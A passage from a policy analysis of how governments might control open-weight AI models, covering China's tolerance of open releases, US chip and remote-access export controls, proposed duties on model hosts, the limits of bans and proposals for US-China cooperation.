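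Webster gives several reasons why China tolerates open models. The models win foreign users and goodwill, help start-ups attract money and staff, and suit companies with too few chips to serve all their customers themselves. He doubts that fear of dissidents will change the policy, since China already monitors online activity closely, but he thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests might.

China may now be moving towards some control. In July, Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* discussed reports that the commerce ministry was talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (now Z.ai) about limits on sending weights abroad. By October, there was a proposal for new export controls. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, interprets the proposal as a demonstration that Beijing could cut off the supply, not a decision to do so. Z.ai had published GLM-5.3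 about a month and a half earlier.

### Chips and rented computing power

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, a September analysis on the legal website Lawfare, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work once weights are public, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Chips, the nearest AI equivalent of fissile material, are the obvious candidate.

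Amodei thinks that China can't build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, and that denying it chips would also slow the training of models that American law can't reach. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) is more sceptical, because developers also improve models by making them more efficient. It notes that the controls have limited Chinese companies' computing power without stopping DeepSeek from releasing strong open models.

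This record is a poor test of what strict controls could do, because Chinese companies could rent controlled chips abroad. According to an expert quoted in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, the White House has said Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia servers in Thailand. American officials had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.

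The regulation of 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. Under its main threshold, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they have reason to know that the centre gives Chinese companies more than 12 million units of processing performance. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, rates just under 16,000 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count together towards the limit. Most shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand also need a licence. The rule is already in force, but the government is taking comments until 18 January 2027.

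The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale points out that the Commerce Department had asked Congress for a law giving it this power, apparently because it thought it needed one. The expert in the Hindustan Times calls the rule long overdue but says it will "all come down to enforcement".

The rule can slow the next Chinese model, but it barely affects misuse of existing ones. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so about 35 of them could hold one copy of Kimi K3. A criminal group could rent that many without coming near the threshold. The threshold also applies only to companies based in China and certain other countries, or with parent companies there.

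Chip controls help mainly by lengthening the capability lag. A lag of eight months instead of four would give defenders twice as much time. Limits on distillation could have a similar effect. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3.

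### Duties on companies that host open models

MacCarthy notes that American law can reach the services that most users of the largest open models rely on, including Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. By September the Trump administration was reportedly considering trade restrictions on Moonshot and an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to a Lawfare article on the dispute.

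A narrower rule for hosts would target dangerous conduct instead of a model's nationality. It could require them to check the identity of large customers, watch for signs of attacks and remove model versions built for abuse. This would restore some of the controls a developer gives up by publishing the weights, but a misuser could still run the model on his own computer, on a rented general-purpose machine or through an uncooperative host abroad.

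Copyright law offers a possible template. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 protects online services from liability for their users' copying if they meet certain conditions, such as closing the accounts of repeat infringers. This protection matters only if the service would otherwise be liable. Sotomayor warned that the Cox ruling had removed that risk for internet providers, and Cox's lawyer conceded that the provision would no longer do anything. Courts are therefore unlikely to impose a duty on hosts of AI models on their own, and legislators would have to write one.

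### Whom a ban would stop

A ban on an open model mostly affects people who obey it. The Atlantic Council cites a survey by the start-up investor Y Combinator in which nearly half the founders who replied used open-weight models in their products. It also asks how a ban on Chinese models would treat one that an American start-up has improved, or a modified version on a server in Europe. Just Security, a law and policy site, says export controls on open models would end open access by making developers check who their users are, and would do little about misuse at home.

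MacCarthy compares this to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. He replies that gun bans have worked in many countries, and that a banned model would be as inconvenient to get as anything else sold on the dark web. The record on guns is more mixed than he suggests, and inconvenience matters little to a professional who needs to download the file only once.

Anderljung and Hazell's ratios show how dangerous a model would have to be to justify a ban. Suppose a ban takes a model away from 99% of its honest users and 40% of would-be misusers. Its Targetedness Ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.4, so the ban is worthwhile only if the model's harms are more than about 2.5 times its benefits. If a duty on hosts stops 20% of misuse and 2% of honest use, the ratio is 10, and the duty is worthwhile once the harms exceed a tenth of the benefits. These percentages are invented,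 but any rule that honest people obey more often than criminals do will have a ratio below 1.

Nobody can recall downloaded copies of a model, so a ban months after its release achieves much less than a decision made beforehand. A late ban could still remove the model from convenient services, which matters for models too large to run at home, but it would do almost nothing about a model that runs on a laptop.

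A national ban also fails if other countries keep publishing. The Manhattan Institute reports that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, and American models 36.5%. An American rule that covered only American developers would not apply to the Chinese models. MacCarthy would instead make compliance with safety rules a condition of selling any model in the United States, wherever it was made, and use this requirement to bargain with China. He thinks the two governments could cooperate on a narrow technical problem, as they already do against child abuse networks and online fraud.

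Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, opposes prohibition because it would leave open-weight models to China. He wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet standards of performance and safety, and to share new safeguards with China, as the United States once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. He also argues that China would take an American proposal for joint rules more seriously if the rules also covered strong American open models. The Manhattan Institute suggests a different incentive, which would let the leading laboratories cooperate on security without breaking competition law if they regularly published capable models that had passed independent risk evaluations.

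Safer American models would mainly help honest users. A criminal choosing among free models will take the most useful one that doesn't refuse him, so one permissive model as capable as the best is enough to undo much of the benefit. Subsidies therefore can't replace an agreement with China. When Trump and Xi met in September, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, Axios reported, but by late 2026 neither had committed to testing open models before release.
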